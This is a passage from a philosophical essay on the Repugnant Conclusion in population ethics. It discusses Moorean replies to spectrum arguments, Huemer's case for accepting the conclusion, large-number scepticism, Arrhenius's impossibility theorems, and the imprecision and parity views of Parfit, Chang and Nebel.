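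The comparison with an author is imperfect because authors know that earlier books, including their own, contained mistakes. This gives them evidence of error that does not depend on disliking what the book implies. In a spectrum argument, the main evidence that some step is false is usually the endpoint judgment. The comparison also works less well when the steps share a source. An author who copied every statement from one almanac, and is 97 percent sure that the almanac has no errors, cannot be 90 percent sure that the book contains an error.

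### Rejecting a premise without finding the mistake

The philosopher G. E. Moore used a similar strategy against sceptics, who argue that we cannot know that the external world exists. Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that the external world exists. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, contrasts this with the standard way to rebut an argument, which is to show what is wrong with one of its premises. Moore argues directly that the sceptic's conclusion is false, which implies that some premise is false but doesn't identify which one.

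Moore defended this by comparing degrees of certainty. Bertrand Russell had made a sceptical argument that relied on four assumptions. Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew he was holding a pencil than that any one of the four was true, let alone all of them.

Kelly's *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 article, examines when such a reply is reasonable. When we look hard for a flaw in an argument and find none, the argument may have no flaw, or it may have one that we are not well informed or clever enough to see. We should accept the conclusion only if the first possibility better explains our failure to find a flaw. If we have very strong grounds for thinking that the conclusion is false, a hidden flaw may be the better explanation.

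According to McPherson, Kelly settles on the norm that a Moorean reply is good when keeping the common-sense belief is more reasonable than accepting the conjunction of the opposing premises. Kelly calls this norm "close to trivial", but the word "conjunction" matters a great deal in a long argument. The norm requires a person to be surer of the endpoint judgment than they are that all the steps hold, but not surer of it than of each step.

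In the independent case, the person started out 90 percent sure that the conclusion was false and 48 percent sure that all the steps were true, so they are entitled to reject some step without knowing which. In the one-principle case, the figures were 90 and 97 percent, so they are not. The formula gives the same results. If the truth of all the steps (s) and the falsity of the conclusion (z) start out independent, ruling out the case where both hold never changes which is more probable.

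This also shows a gap in a principle that Rinard uses against Moore's followers in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. Rinard assumes that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so it can overturn a common-sense belief if each premise is more worthy of belief than that belief. This is correct for an argument with one premise, but an argument with 24 independent premises can be much weaker than any of them.

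### The objection that this is dogmatism

If people may reject an argument just because they dislike its conclusion, no argument could change their minds. Lycan, who defends Moore, discusses the sceptic's protest at being "ruled out by fiat". The sceptic asks why common sense should be treated as innocent until proven guilty when the sceptic's hypothesis is not.

Kelly admits that the Moorean reply is hard to distinguish from dogmatism. But if it is dogmatism, he says, it is an unusually modest kind, because it rests on the reasoner's own limitations. The sceptic, by contrast, insists that an argument that appears flawless probably is flawless, even though sceptics elsewhere tell us not to trust appearances.

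Another difference is that dogmatists keep the same confidence whatever argument they hear, while the person with independent steps had to raise their credence in the conclusion from 10 to 18 percent. A second argument, equally strong and with unrelated premises, would raise it to 29 percent. A third such argument would raise it to 44 percent, and a fourth to 61 percent. They may therefore reject the first few arguments and still end up accepting the conclusion. The increases should be smaller for the Repugnant Conclusion, since many of the known arguments for it share premises.

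This reply works only if people are willing to revise their starting credences as well. Rinard points out that careful thought can reverse an initial comparison. It seems obvious that there are more positive integers than positive even integers, and less obvious that two sets have the same size whenever their members can be paired off exactly. But once people understand the second claim, they should give up the first, since each positive integer pairs with its double.

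We also cannot settle the matter by counting judgments. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads, and has judged many cases this way. When they learn that tosses of a fair coin are independent, they may rightly accept that principle and give up all those judgments. Similarly, the 24 judgments about the steps do not outweigh the one about the endpoint just because there are more of them, especially if they all come from one way of thinking.

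McPherson objects that confidence is a poor guide without some check on where it comes from. Someone may be so sure of astrology that no new information would change their mind, but that doesn't make their belief reasonable. McPherson treats confidence as only one sign of good evidence. Others are whether people without philosophical training agree, how much else we would have to revise, whether the belief fits our best methods of inquiry, and whether there is a credible debunking explanation of it.

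McPherson thinks moral judgments do much worse on these measures than "I have hands". Moral disagreement is common, and emotion, self-interest and social pressure can influence what seems right. Even the claim that it is wrong to torture children for fun is therefore a weaker starting point than Moore's claim that he has hands, though it may still be strong enough to defeat a weak argument.

Psychologists and philosophers have offered reasons to distrust our judgment about the endpoint of a spectrum argument. But a person who discounts that judgment because moral intuitions are unreliable has to discount our judgments about the steps for the same reason, unless they can show that something specific distorts our view of the endpoint and not our view of the steps.

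## Testing the rejection of the conclusion: Huemer's case for accepting it

Huemer thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. He gives four arguments for the conclusion, names four biases that could make it seem false, and argues that every theory that avoids it implies something worse.

### From wonderful lives to poor ones in two steps

His main argument compares three populations.

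| Population | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The move from A to A+ gives every original person one more unit of welfare and adds 99 million people whose lives are barely worth living. Huemer's Benign Addition Principle is that a change makes things better if it benefits everyone already there and adds only lives worth living. He supports it with the principle that one outcome is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original million prefer a welfare level of 101 to 100, and he thinks the added people would rather live at 1 than not live at all.

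A+ and Z contain the same 100 million people. Moving to Z takes 98 units from each of the best-off million, 98 million in total, and gives 2 units to each of the others, 198 million in total. Z therefore has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. Under the principle Huemer calls Non-anti-egalitarianism, a population with all three advantages over another of the same size is better. Denying this principle apparently requires believing that equality can make things worse, which almost nobody believes.

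By transitivity, Z is better than A. Huemer has another argument for transitivity besides the money pump. Suppose K is better than L, L is better than M, M is better than N, and N is better than K, and that the four are independent of each other. Having K and M should be better than having L and N, because K is better than L and M is better than N. But L is also better than M, and N is better than K, so having L and N should be better than having K and M.

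The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö had defended the Repugnant Conclusion in a similar way in 2002. Tännsjö (2020) restates the argument in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*. The first step benefits the existing people and adds others who are less happy. Each later step levels out the differences, with the worse off gaining more than the better off lose, and adds more people. Tännsjö finds the idea implicit in Parfit's 1984 book, although Parfit never used it to defend the conclusion. Egalitarians may dislike the new inequality, but Tännsjö replies that the added people have no complaint, because they would otherwise not have existed.

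This argument is harder to resist than the 24-step chain. It has only two steps, each of a definite size, so Broome's worry about a sequence that never reaches the conclusion does not apply. A person who is certain of transitivity and still confidently rejects the conclusion must seriously doubt at least one of the two steps. The argument also needs far fewer people. If we multiply each of its populations by 10,000, it starts with the ten billion people of P0 and ends with a trillion people at welfare 3, while P24 contains 2.8 × 10^21 people.

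Both steps still have opponents. Jan Narveson holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that nobody is made better off by being created. This supports the first step, since the original million gain. If the gains in the second step also outweigh the losses, Z is better than A+. But Z is worse than A, because it is worse for the million people who exist in both and better for nobody, so the ranking is circular. Others might resist the second step because it takes away every wonderful life. Parfit resists it on this ground in his alternative, which Huemer criticizes as strongly anti-egalitarian.

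### Three supporting arguments

Jon and Mary have two children and are thinking about a third, who would have a good life but make the parents slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have the child, which sounds reasonable. They have the child anyway and name her Sally. Twenty years later, everything has gone as expected, and the friend remarks at dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. This sounds outrageous, although it is the same claim in the past tense.

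Huemer thinks the second reaction is correct and attributes the first to a bias towards people who already exist. If Sally's life makes up for her parents' small loss, more such lives could make up for more such losses, which suggests a series of improvements from A to Z. This argument seems weaker than the main one. The friend's remark at dinner would be cruel even if it were true, so our horror is poor evidence that it is false. Sally's story also does not specify how large the later steps are, so the series might never reach Z.

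Huemer next argues that more time or more people can make up for less intense benefits. Suppose that watching a music video and eating a sandwich each give a person welfare 10 for five minutes, and neither affects the enjoyment of the other. Enjoying both at once gives welfare 20 for five minutes, and enjoying them in turn gives welfare 10 for ten minutes, which seems just as good. It also seems no worse if Sue gets the video and Mary gets the sandwich. Huemer thinks this holds even if Mary will exist only for the five minutes she spends eating it. Doubling the number of people would then make up for halving their average welfare. Five such changes lead from a million people with welfare 100 to 32 million people with welfare of about 3.

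Huemer generalizes from the sandwich example because he sees nothing special about these particular benefits. An opponent could accept everything he says about the sandwich and still deny that a wonderful life is equivalent to a large number of small pleasures, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already denies this.

Huemer's last and simplest argument is that worthwhile lives are good, more of a good thing is better, and enough small amounts of value add up to any amount. The controversial assumption is that additional lives do not lose value as their number grows. Huemer points out that $100 is worth less to a millionaire than to a poor person because it adds less to their welfare, but this explanation cannot apply to welfare itself. And if anthropologists found that more people had lived in the past than we thought, we would not have less reason to prevent a nuclear war.

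Huemer also considers creating a million people at welfare 10 along with one person at −10. If that is acceptable, it seems acceptable to do it any number of times. But if the total value of happy lives approached a ceiling while every unhappy life remained equally bad, enough repetitions would make the result bad overall.

Huemer intends each of these arguments to work even if the others fail, but a single view can block all four. Suppose that a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above 10, and makes the world worse if it is below 10. A is then worth 90 million, A+ is worth −800 million and Z is worth −700 million, so the first step makes the world much worse. The view also implies that adding people at a small cost to those who already exist cannot keep improving the world all the way down to Z, that lives at 3 cannot replace lives at 100, and that more worthwhile lives are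 not always better. Someone who takes this view seriously should not treat the four arguments as independent evidence.

### Biases that might produce the rejection

People comparing A and Z may imagine living in each and ask which they would prefer. Almost everyone would rather live in A, but this preference ignores how many people get to live. Huemer mentions a fairer comparison, proposed by Tännsjö, between living in Z for certain and a gamble with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist. If the chance of living in A is 1 in 100, the gamble has an expected welfare of 1, compared with 3 in Z. A person who still prefers the gamble is not just choosing the world they would enjoy more.

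The second bias is that we have trouble imagining large numbers. A million years and a billion years feel much the same to us, although the second is a thousand times longer. Once a population is large, our feelings about it depend strongly on how well its members live and only weakly on its size. Z's main advantage is supposed to be its size, so these feelings would favour A whether or not size matters morally.

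We also make mistakes when we add up small quantities. Huemer cites a study in which people were more willing to wear seat belts when researchers told them the risk of injury over a lifetime rather than per trip. He also asks how thick a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would become if it were folded in half fifty times. Most people guess less than a hundred feet, but the answer is about 18 million miles. He thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they judge that no number of slightly good lives could be worth a million wonderful ones.

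The fourth bias is that we may underrate poor lives. It is hard to tell a life at 2 from one at −1, yet a world full of the first is good and a world full of the second is bad. If we try to imagine a life of uniform mild pleasure, we may react to how boring and meaningless it would be, and so imagine a life not worth living. Tännsjö goes further and suggests that the lives of privileged people today may be barely worth living. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that this claim is controversial. Huemer's point also doesn't depend on it, since it requires only that our impressions of such lives are imprecise.

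These biases matter in the two-step argument because they seem to affect our judgment about the endpoint more than our judgments about its principles. We can see that a change benefits everyone, or that one population is both better off on average and more equal than another, without picturing 99 million people. The contrast is less clear in the 24-step chain, where comparing P23 with P24 means comparing populations of around 10^21 people. If we cannot trust our intuitions about such numbers, we should trust the late steps less too.

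Learning that an intuition may be biased can change what one should believe without showing that the intuition is false. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that Huemer's principles all hold and 90 percent sure that Z is not better than A, and treats these as independent. Both can't be true, and ruling out that case leaves them 36 percent confident that Z is better. If learning about the biases had first reduced their confidence that Z is not better to 60 percent, they would end up 77 percent confident that it is better.

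### Whether large numbers are to blame

Broome defends a strong version of the second point, which critics call large number scepticism. When populations reach tens of billions, he says, "these numbers are beyond intuition". He concludes that we should rely on theory, as engineers do when they build bridges across broad rivers.

In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) replies with a case about pain. Many people judge that two years of excruciating torture for one person is worse than any number of mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person. Pummer grants that we cannot imagine billions of years of hangnail pain and asks what we would think if we could.

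Many people who imagine 4 years of it, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, remain equally sure at every stage that the torture is worse. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change their minds, they should become less confident as they approach it. Since they do not, they have reason to think that no number would change their minds. He believes that most of this reasoning also applies to the Repugnant Conclusion.

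How convincing this is depends on where the turning point would be. If a minute of torture were a million times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain, two million years of hangnails would equal the torture. Reaching that total from 4 years takes about 19 doublings, and reaching 128 years takes only 5, so the person might not notice any loss of confidence yet. But Pummer suggests we can also imagine a football crowd whose members each suffer for a year, which would cover about 14 of the 19 doublings.

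He also considers an argument in the other direction. It may seem that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, that 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on. If we stayed confident as the numbers grew, this would suggest that enough hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people do lose confidence when the torture lasts minutes or hours. At that rate, a minute of torture corresponds to 600,000 hangnail pains, or just over a year's worth. We can imagine that much pain, so an inability to grasp large numbers does not explain why people lose confidence.

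Huemer discusses a similar shift in judgments about pleasure. Some people think no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy. At the same ratio, fifty years of ecstasy would correspond to about 1.6 trillion years of mild pleasure. Huemer thinks we miss the value of that much mild pleasure because we cannot grasp such a long period. Pummer's smaller example is a problem for this explanation, at least for people who share his reactions.

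Experiments on insensitivity to scale have limited relevance to whether many mild harms can outweigh an extreme one. In a typical study, people offer about the same amount of money to help a small group as a large one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that the victims in such studies all suffer from the same problem. The results conflict with the plausible idea that more victims of one problem deserve more help, but a person could correct this mistake and still deny that many mild harms can outweigh an extreme one.

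Insensitivity to large numbers weakens one kind of support for rejecting the conclusion. If people react the same way to a hundred million lives at welfare 3 as to 10^21 such lives, the second reaction is not additional evidence that numbers do not matter.

In *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives the most extensive reply to the sceptics, answering Broome, Huemer, Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton. He examines four kinds of evidence: surveys of what people would pay for public goods, people's declining sensitivity to additional deaths, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and the finding that single victims move people more than groups do. He argues that none of it makes the sceptical case convincing.

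A simpler test is to use smaller numbers. If we divide Huemer's populations by a million, the same principles lead from one person at welfare level 100 to one at 101 and 99 at 1, and then to a hundred people at 3. Anyone can picture a hundred people, so someone who still thinks the single wonderful life is at least as good as the hundred lives at 3 cannot attribute that judgment to trouble imagining large numbers. Someone who no longer thinks so should ask why, since the proportions are the same. They may have misjudged the original populations because of their size, or they may value something that a large population of flourishing people has and a single person lacks.

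In a student essay, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, Jacobsson (2019) raises such smaller versions as a problem for Broome. Jacobsson also discusses Johan Gustafsson's different diagnosis, that extreme trade-offs mislead us even when the numbers are small. This would rescue part of the sceptical case, because trading one life at 100 for a hundred lives at 3 is still very uneven.

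Tännsjö proposes varying the lives as well. In one version, the people in A and Z live in much the same way, but those in A live for many hundreds of years, while Z has one generation after another of people with ordinary lifespans. It isn't obvious that A is better. In another version, A contains ten billion contented blue whales and Z contains a vast number of ordinary humans, whose troubles almost cancel out their happiness. He argues that if the conclusion seems repugnant only in some versions, we are objecting to a special feature of those versions.

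These examples can show only so much, because rejecting the conclusion requires just one excellent population that no population of lives barely worth living can beat. If A seems unimpressive when it consists of whales, that does not help defend the conclusion when A consists of flourishing humans. Changing Z is more relevant, because the rejection must hold for every kind of life barely worth living. If enough people with short but happy lives would be better than A, the conclusion is true of A, no matter how bad a drab version of Z would be.

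### Whether the alternatives are worse

Huemer also argues that rejecting the conclusion creates bigger problems than accepting it. Philosophers have proposed many theories to avoid the conclusion, and each has unwelcome implications.

| View | Why Z is not better than A | An unwelcome implication |
|---|---|---|
| Only average welfare matters | Z has a much lower average | Adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones |
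| Only lives above a critical level improve the world | Lives at 3 are below the level | Enough worthwhile lives can be worse than a world of torment |
| Extra lives count for less in larger populations | Z's additional people count for little | Whether to have a child can depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were |
| An outcome is better only if it is better for someone | Z is better for nobody who exists in A | Creating ten billion people in agony is no worse if everyone alive now benefits slightly |

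The first of these implications is the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, illustrates it with a population of one person at welfare 100, to which we add either two people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the two happy people lowers the average to 34, while adding the unhappy person lowers it only to 49.5, so adding the unhappy person is better if average welfare is what matters. Arrhenius gets the same ranking from a theory described by Yew-Kwang Ng, which combines average welfare with a declining weight for extra people. It gives a value of about 92 to adding the two happy people and about 94 to adding the unhappy one.

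The critical-level view implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of people whose lives are worse than nothing, some population of people with worthwhile lives would be worse. Suppose the critical level is 10. A life of torment at −100 counts for −110, so a million such lives count for −110 million. A life at 3 counts for −7, so 16 million such lives count for −112 million. On this view, then, a world of 16 million people who are all glad to be alive would be worse than a world of a million people in torment. This seems much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

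But the total view has a similar problem. It implies that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, the terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives. Arrhenius (2011) calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. A million people in torment at −100 and 67 million people at 3 have a total welfare of 101 million, slightly more than the million people at 100 in A.

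Someone who gives suffering extra weight can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the very repugnant version. Huemer cannot do this because he also accepts that, as far as welfare is concerned, only total welfare determines how good a population is. Tännsjö thinks the very repugnant version is no worse if the terrible lives are merely very long and slightly bad at each moment. He allows that it may seem repugnant if people suffer terribly at each moment, but he treats that as a separate concern about intense suffering.

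The comparison therefore supports the Repugnant Conclusion over several theories designed to avoid it, but does not clearly support the total view. Anyone persuaded by the problems with rejecting the conclusion should also consider the problems with whatever theory they adopt to accept it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Testing theories one by one can't rule out that someone will find a better one. Impossibility theorems address this by proving that no theory can have every desirable feature on a given list. Huemer's short argument provides a simple result of this kind, that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must reject transitivity, his principle about self-interest or his principle about equality.

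Arrhenius has proved stronger results from weaker assumptions. His 2011 theorem uses five conditions, which are roughly these:

1. Of two equally large populations, one with perfect equality is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
2. Raising enough people from very low to very high positive welfare makes up for a slight loss to one person.
3. A slight loss to one of the best off can be made up for by bringing enough worse-off people up to the level that this person falls to.
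4. Some number of people with negative welfare is bad enough that adding any number of people with positive welfare would be at least as good as adding them.
5. Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives would be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

According to the theorem, no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The total view fails the fifth, and the critical-level view fails the fourth.

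None of the five conditions requires avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, though the fifth comes close to requiring that we avoid the very repugnant version. Someone who accepts the ordinary version therefore still faces the contradiction and must give up one of the conditions, and the theorem does not determine which. This weakens the claim that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion solves the problem.

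Giving up transitivity may not help either. Arrhenius says he can restate such theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. They then lead to a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

The theorems assume that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare, as Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. Without this assumption, some theories can satisfy all the conditions by ranking certain goods above any amount of others. Broome's criticism of Parfit's chain raises a similar issue about whether a series of small steps ever reaches the end of the chain. Thornley calls the assumption dubious, but he adapts the theorems to risky prospects without relying on it.

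### A position between accepting and rejecting

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, including Broome, Tännsjö, Ng and Gustafsson, published the joint statement *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* in *Utilitas* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). Spears (2021), who also signed it, quotes its main claim: the fact that an approach to population ethics implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that the approach is inadequate.

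This is weaker than saying that the conclusion is true. Some signatories believe it, others are unsure but think it would not matter much if it were true, and others doubt that it makes sense. Someone who is only 20 percent confident in the conclusion could sign the statement, because they might be even less confident in every theory that avoids it. They could still count the conclusion against theories that imply it, but they could no longer reject a theory for implying it before considering anything else.

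Readers of Spears's online announcement objected that the statement contained little new argument and put social pressure on people who disagreed. One pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, so there might be 30 equally prominent people on the other side. Another replied that the field had spent decades trying to avoid the conclusion and had paid too little attention to arguments for accepting it. The names of 29 self-selected experts show that people who know the arguments well can regard the conclusion as an open question, though they do not establish what most experts think. A person should therefore hesitate to treat the conclusion as obviously false.

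### Questions to ask about an endpoint judgment

Huemer proposes five signs that we should revise an intuition: it conflicts with other strong and widely shared beliefs; a plausible bias explains it; several independent arguments oppose it; it lacks support beyond itself; and the opposing view has a simple explanation. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about what to revise when only the first sign is present, but that keeping the intuition is dogmatic when all five are.

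The rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion clearly has the first and last signs. It is less clear that it has the others, because critics dispute the role of large numbers, the arguments against the rejection share a weakness, and people who reject the conclusion may be able to explain why some goods matter more than others. Huemer has shown that we should be less confident in the rejection, but the charge of dogmatism is too strong.

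One can put the following questions to the endpoint judgment in any spectrum argument:

- Am I judging which option is better, or which one I would rather experience?
- Do I make the same judgment when the numbers are small enough to imagine and the proportions stay the same?
- Does my judgment hold for every version of the last option that the argument allows, or only for the version that first came to mind?
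- If a bias might explain my judgment, would it also affect my judgments about the steps?
- Can I explain why the last option is not better without simply repeating that it isn't?
- How many of the arguments against my judgment would remain if I rejected one premise that they share?
- What else would I have to accept if I kept the judgment, and what would I have to accept if I gave it up?

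## Testing the steps: Parfit's refusal and the search for the false step

Parfit rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, which Huemer accepts, and denies the steps that lead to it. This is awkward because each step looks harmless. In his 2016 paper, Parfit tries to deny them without saying anything harder to believe than the conclusion itself.

### Parfit's answer

Parfit begins by conceding much to his opponents, including what he calls the Simple View, on which anyone's existence is in itself good if their life is worth living. This goodness does not shrink as the number of such people grows, so the total has no upper limit. Like Huemer, he rejects the view that extra good lives count for less and less while extra lives of agony stay equally bad.

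He then claims that some lives are lexically better than others. One kind of thing is lexically better than another when enough of it is better than any amount of the other, even though more of the other always adds value. Parfit thinks that enough lives of some high quality are better than any number of lives that are worth living but lack such things as art, science, deep love and bringing up children well. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, trace this concern to a view Parfit discussed in the 1980s, on which losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if people gain a great deal overall. He called that view "crazy", and one objection to it was that it gave too little weight to relieving suffering.

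The Simple View and the lexical claim seem to contradict each other. If the value of lives at welfare 4 has no upper limit, enough of them should surpass any fixed value, including that of ten billion lives at 100. Parfit agrees that this would follow if the goodness of an outcome were a number or a position on a line, but he denies that it is either. It would be odd to say that Bach and Einstein were exactly equal in genius, yet we can compare composers with scientists, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. Most plausibly, Bach and Einstein were imprecisely equal, meaning that neither was greater and that a slightly more gifted Bach might still not have been greater than Einstein. Parfit thinks this imprecision does not come from vague words and would remain even if we knew all the facts.

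When comparisons are imprecise, "not worse than" is not transitive. A career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than one as a doctor, which might be no worse than one as a slightly more successful writer. But the first writing career is worse than the second.

### Where "better" gives way in the 24-step chain

Critics of lexical views point out that neighbours in the chain are very alike. If lives at 100 are lexically better than lives at 4, it seems there must be a sharp break somewhere. For example, P12, at welfare 52, might be better than any number of people at 48. Such a break is hard to believe wherever it comes.

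Parfit avoids it by saying that P13 is neither better nor worse than P12. He says the same of all the other steps, so from the first step, the claim is only "not worse" rather than "better". Since "not worse than" is not transitive here, 24 such steps do not imply that P24 is no worse than P0. The next table shows one way to fill in the details, using invented boundaries.

| Populations | Welfare | Compared with the population just before | Compared with P0 |
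|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P7 | 96 to 72 | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |
| P8 to P13 | 68 to 48 | Neither better nor worse | Indeterminate whether worse |
| P14 to P24 | 44 to 4 | Neither better nor worse | Worse |

No population in the table is better than its successor, let alone better than any number of people at the next level. The change happens in comparisons with P0, and it has no sharp boundary because some of those comparisons are indeterminate.

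His own example is a series of imaginary people who stop developing at ever younger ages. The best adult lives might not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, and those lives might not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on down to infancy. But the best adult lives could still be lexically better than the best lives of people who never develop beyond infancy.

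Huemer's two-step argument needs a separate reply, because its second step involves a large loss. In Parfit's version, that step lowers the best lives from level 200 to 2 and raises a million times as many people from 1 to 2. He denies that this is an improvement, because everything that made the best lives excellent disappears. He adds that if there were no other options, we might still be obliged to take the step, and so to make things go worse, because the same people would share a larger total more equally.

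Parfit has much less to say about a third argument, which supports the small steps themselves. It starts with 10,000 people at level 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds ten billion people at 95, which seems an improvement. The second change puts everyone at 99, so the original 10,000 lose 2 units each and the ten billion gain 4 each. Parfit has to say that the second change makes things no better. He admits that this claim is not plausible in itself and defends it only as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

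### Last populations that keep the best things in life

Parfit originally based imprecision on a difference in population size alone. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius recalls persuading him that a conflict between values, such as quality and quantity, was a more likely source. Arrhenius doubts that even this version works.

In the argument with 10,000 people, he finds no real conflict between quality and quantity. The ten billion people may rise from 95 to 99 because the best things in their lives get better. If so, a few people lose slightly in quality while many gain more. Or everyone might have the same good things before and after, with only the pains shared more equally.

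The same point threatens Parfit's treatment of the main chain. Parfit leaves aside the version of the last population in which great goods barely outweigh great evils, which he calls Roller-Coaster Z. Arrhenius shows why he cannot:

1. Nobody in Roller-Coaster Z lacks the best things in life, so imprecision due to their loss cannot stop a chain that leads there. Suppose that Roller-Coaster Z is therefore better than P0.
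2. Now imagine equally many people with drab lives, each slightly better for the person living it than a life in Roller-Coaster Z.
3. That drab population is better than Roller-Coaster Z, since everyone is better off and all are equal.
4. So the drab population is better than P0, which is the version of the conclusion that Parfit most wanted to avoid.

A defender could resist the first step by treating terrible suffering as lexically bad. Adding people along with more such suffering would then be another conflict of values. This extension seems natural, but it complicates the view and doesn't help with the ten billion people who rise from 95 to 99.

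Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, reaches a similar result by shortening lives. The chain starts with people who have the best lives humans could have. Each step makes the lives shorter and the people more numerous, but keeps the quality of every moment the same. Nothing changes in kind along the chain, so the comparisons should be precise, just as twenty seconds of a pain are exactly twice as bad as ten seconds of it. The chain ends with a vast number of people who each live for one ecstatic minute, and Parfit's view therefore implies that this population is better than the first.

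Next, Fanciullo adds a hundred drab but worthwhile years to each of these lives and spreads the minute of ecstasy across them. Everyone gains and loses nothing, so this seems a further improvement. By transitivity, a vast population with drab lives and one minute of ecstasy each is better than the population with the best possible lives. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion is unlikely to accept this.

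How much this proves depends on what the best things in life are. If they are experiences, a minute can contain them. If they include things like bringing up a child, a minute is too short, because a person who lives that long with false memories of having done it has not done it. Shortening a life would then eventually remove some of the best things from it, and the comparisons would become imprecise again. But Parfit does not seem able to give this reply, because he says that a world of very short lives would still contain some of the best things in life.

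### How much incomparability the answer needs

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, report a proof by Toby Handfield that one step where neither population is better is not enough to block the conclusion. Suppose P0 is better than P24, and every step is an improvement except the thirteenth, where neither population is better. The first 12 steps make P12 better than P0, and the last 11 make P24 better than P13. Since P0 is better than P24, it follows by transitivity that P12 is better than P13. The thirteenth step is then a sharp break, which contradicts the assumption that neither population is better. The contradiction disappears if there are two steps where neither population is better.

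Handfield and Rabinowicz later showed that blocking the chain also requires at least two steps where no increase in the size of the next population, however great, would make it better than the one before. Suppose P13 is not better than P12, but would be if it had a thousand times as many people. Then we can repair the chain by using the larger version of P13 and enlarging the later populations to match.

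The main drawback of Parfit's answer is its implication that ten to the power of a hundred people at welfare 48 would not be better than a much smaller population at 52. Arrhenius calls such imprecision "greedy", because one would expect it to end at some point as more and more people gain. Parfit accepts it at every step, although two steps would be enough for his answer. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that, near the top of the chain, this implies that taking one second of pleasure from each excellent life in exchange for millions more such lives would not make things better.

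On a more modest version, most of the 24 step judgments would be true, and the false ones would come where something valuable is running out. This version still implies that no gain in numbers can make up for some slight losses of quality. But it doesn't imply this about the step from 100 to 96, where the claim is least believable.

### Chang's alternative: populations on a par

Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that the chain breaks in the middle but denies that neighbouring populations there are incomparable. Suppose a third population has the welfare of P12 and the size of P13. This population is better than P12, so it is comparable with P12. P13 differs from it only in having slightly lower welfare. If a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparable things into incomparable ones, P12 and P13 are comparable too.

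She proposes that they are on a par, which she treats as a fourth way for things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Soho and the Upper West Side may be on a par as places to live. An extra coffee bar would improve the Upper West Side without making it better than Soho, so the two were not exactly equal without it.

Chang thinks the steps attract people because a large gain in numbers can make up for a small loss of quality, and parity lets her keep that idea. On the usual view, a gain makes up for a loss only if the new outcome is equal or better, and if it is equal, adding one more person makes it better. On Chang's view, a gain can also make up for a loss by moving the outcome from worse to on a par, and the chain of improvements stops there.

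Chang still needs parity to hold however much the numbers increase. She explains this by saying that some outcomes belong to a "neighbourhood" of value in which more of the same no longer changes how they compare. A world where vast numbers of people live at subsistence is still such a world if we add a googol more. Chang accepts the strange consequence that a billion people at subsistence would be on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand, even though the extra lives are worth living and nobody is worse off. This is at least as hard to accept as the persistent gaps that neighbourhoods were meant to explain.

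Chang also argues that lexical views are too narrow, because some chains reach a false conclusion even when the first option is not lexically better than the last. Her example starts with 1,000 people who have upper-class lives. Each step adds one person and slightly lowers everyone's quality of life, until about 1,050 people have lower-class lives. This is clearly no improvement, though a vast number of lower-class lives might be better than the original thousand. But if total welfare has to rise, fifty extra people can make up only for a fall in each person's welfare from 100 to about 95, so steps large enough to reach lower-class lives would not look like improvements.

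### Nebel's alternative: two kinds of well-being

In the original chain, one number stands for how well a life goes. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, gives each life two numbers. One measures important goods, which might include knowledge, virtue and friendship, and the other measures trivial goods such as mild pleasures. He adds up each kind separately and then compares the totals by three rules:

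- If one population has more important good than another by over some threshold Δ, it is better, whatever the trivial totals are.
- If it has at least as much of both kinds, it is at least as good.
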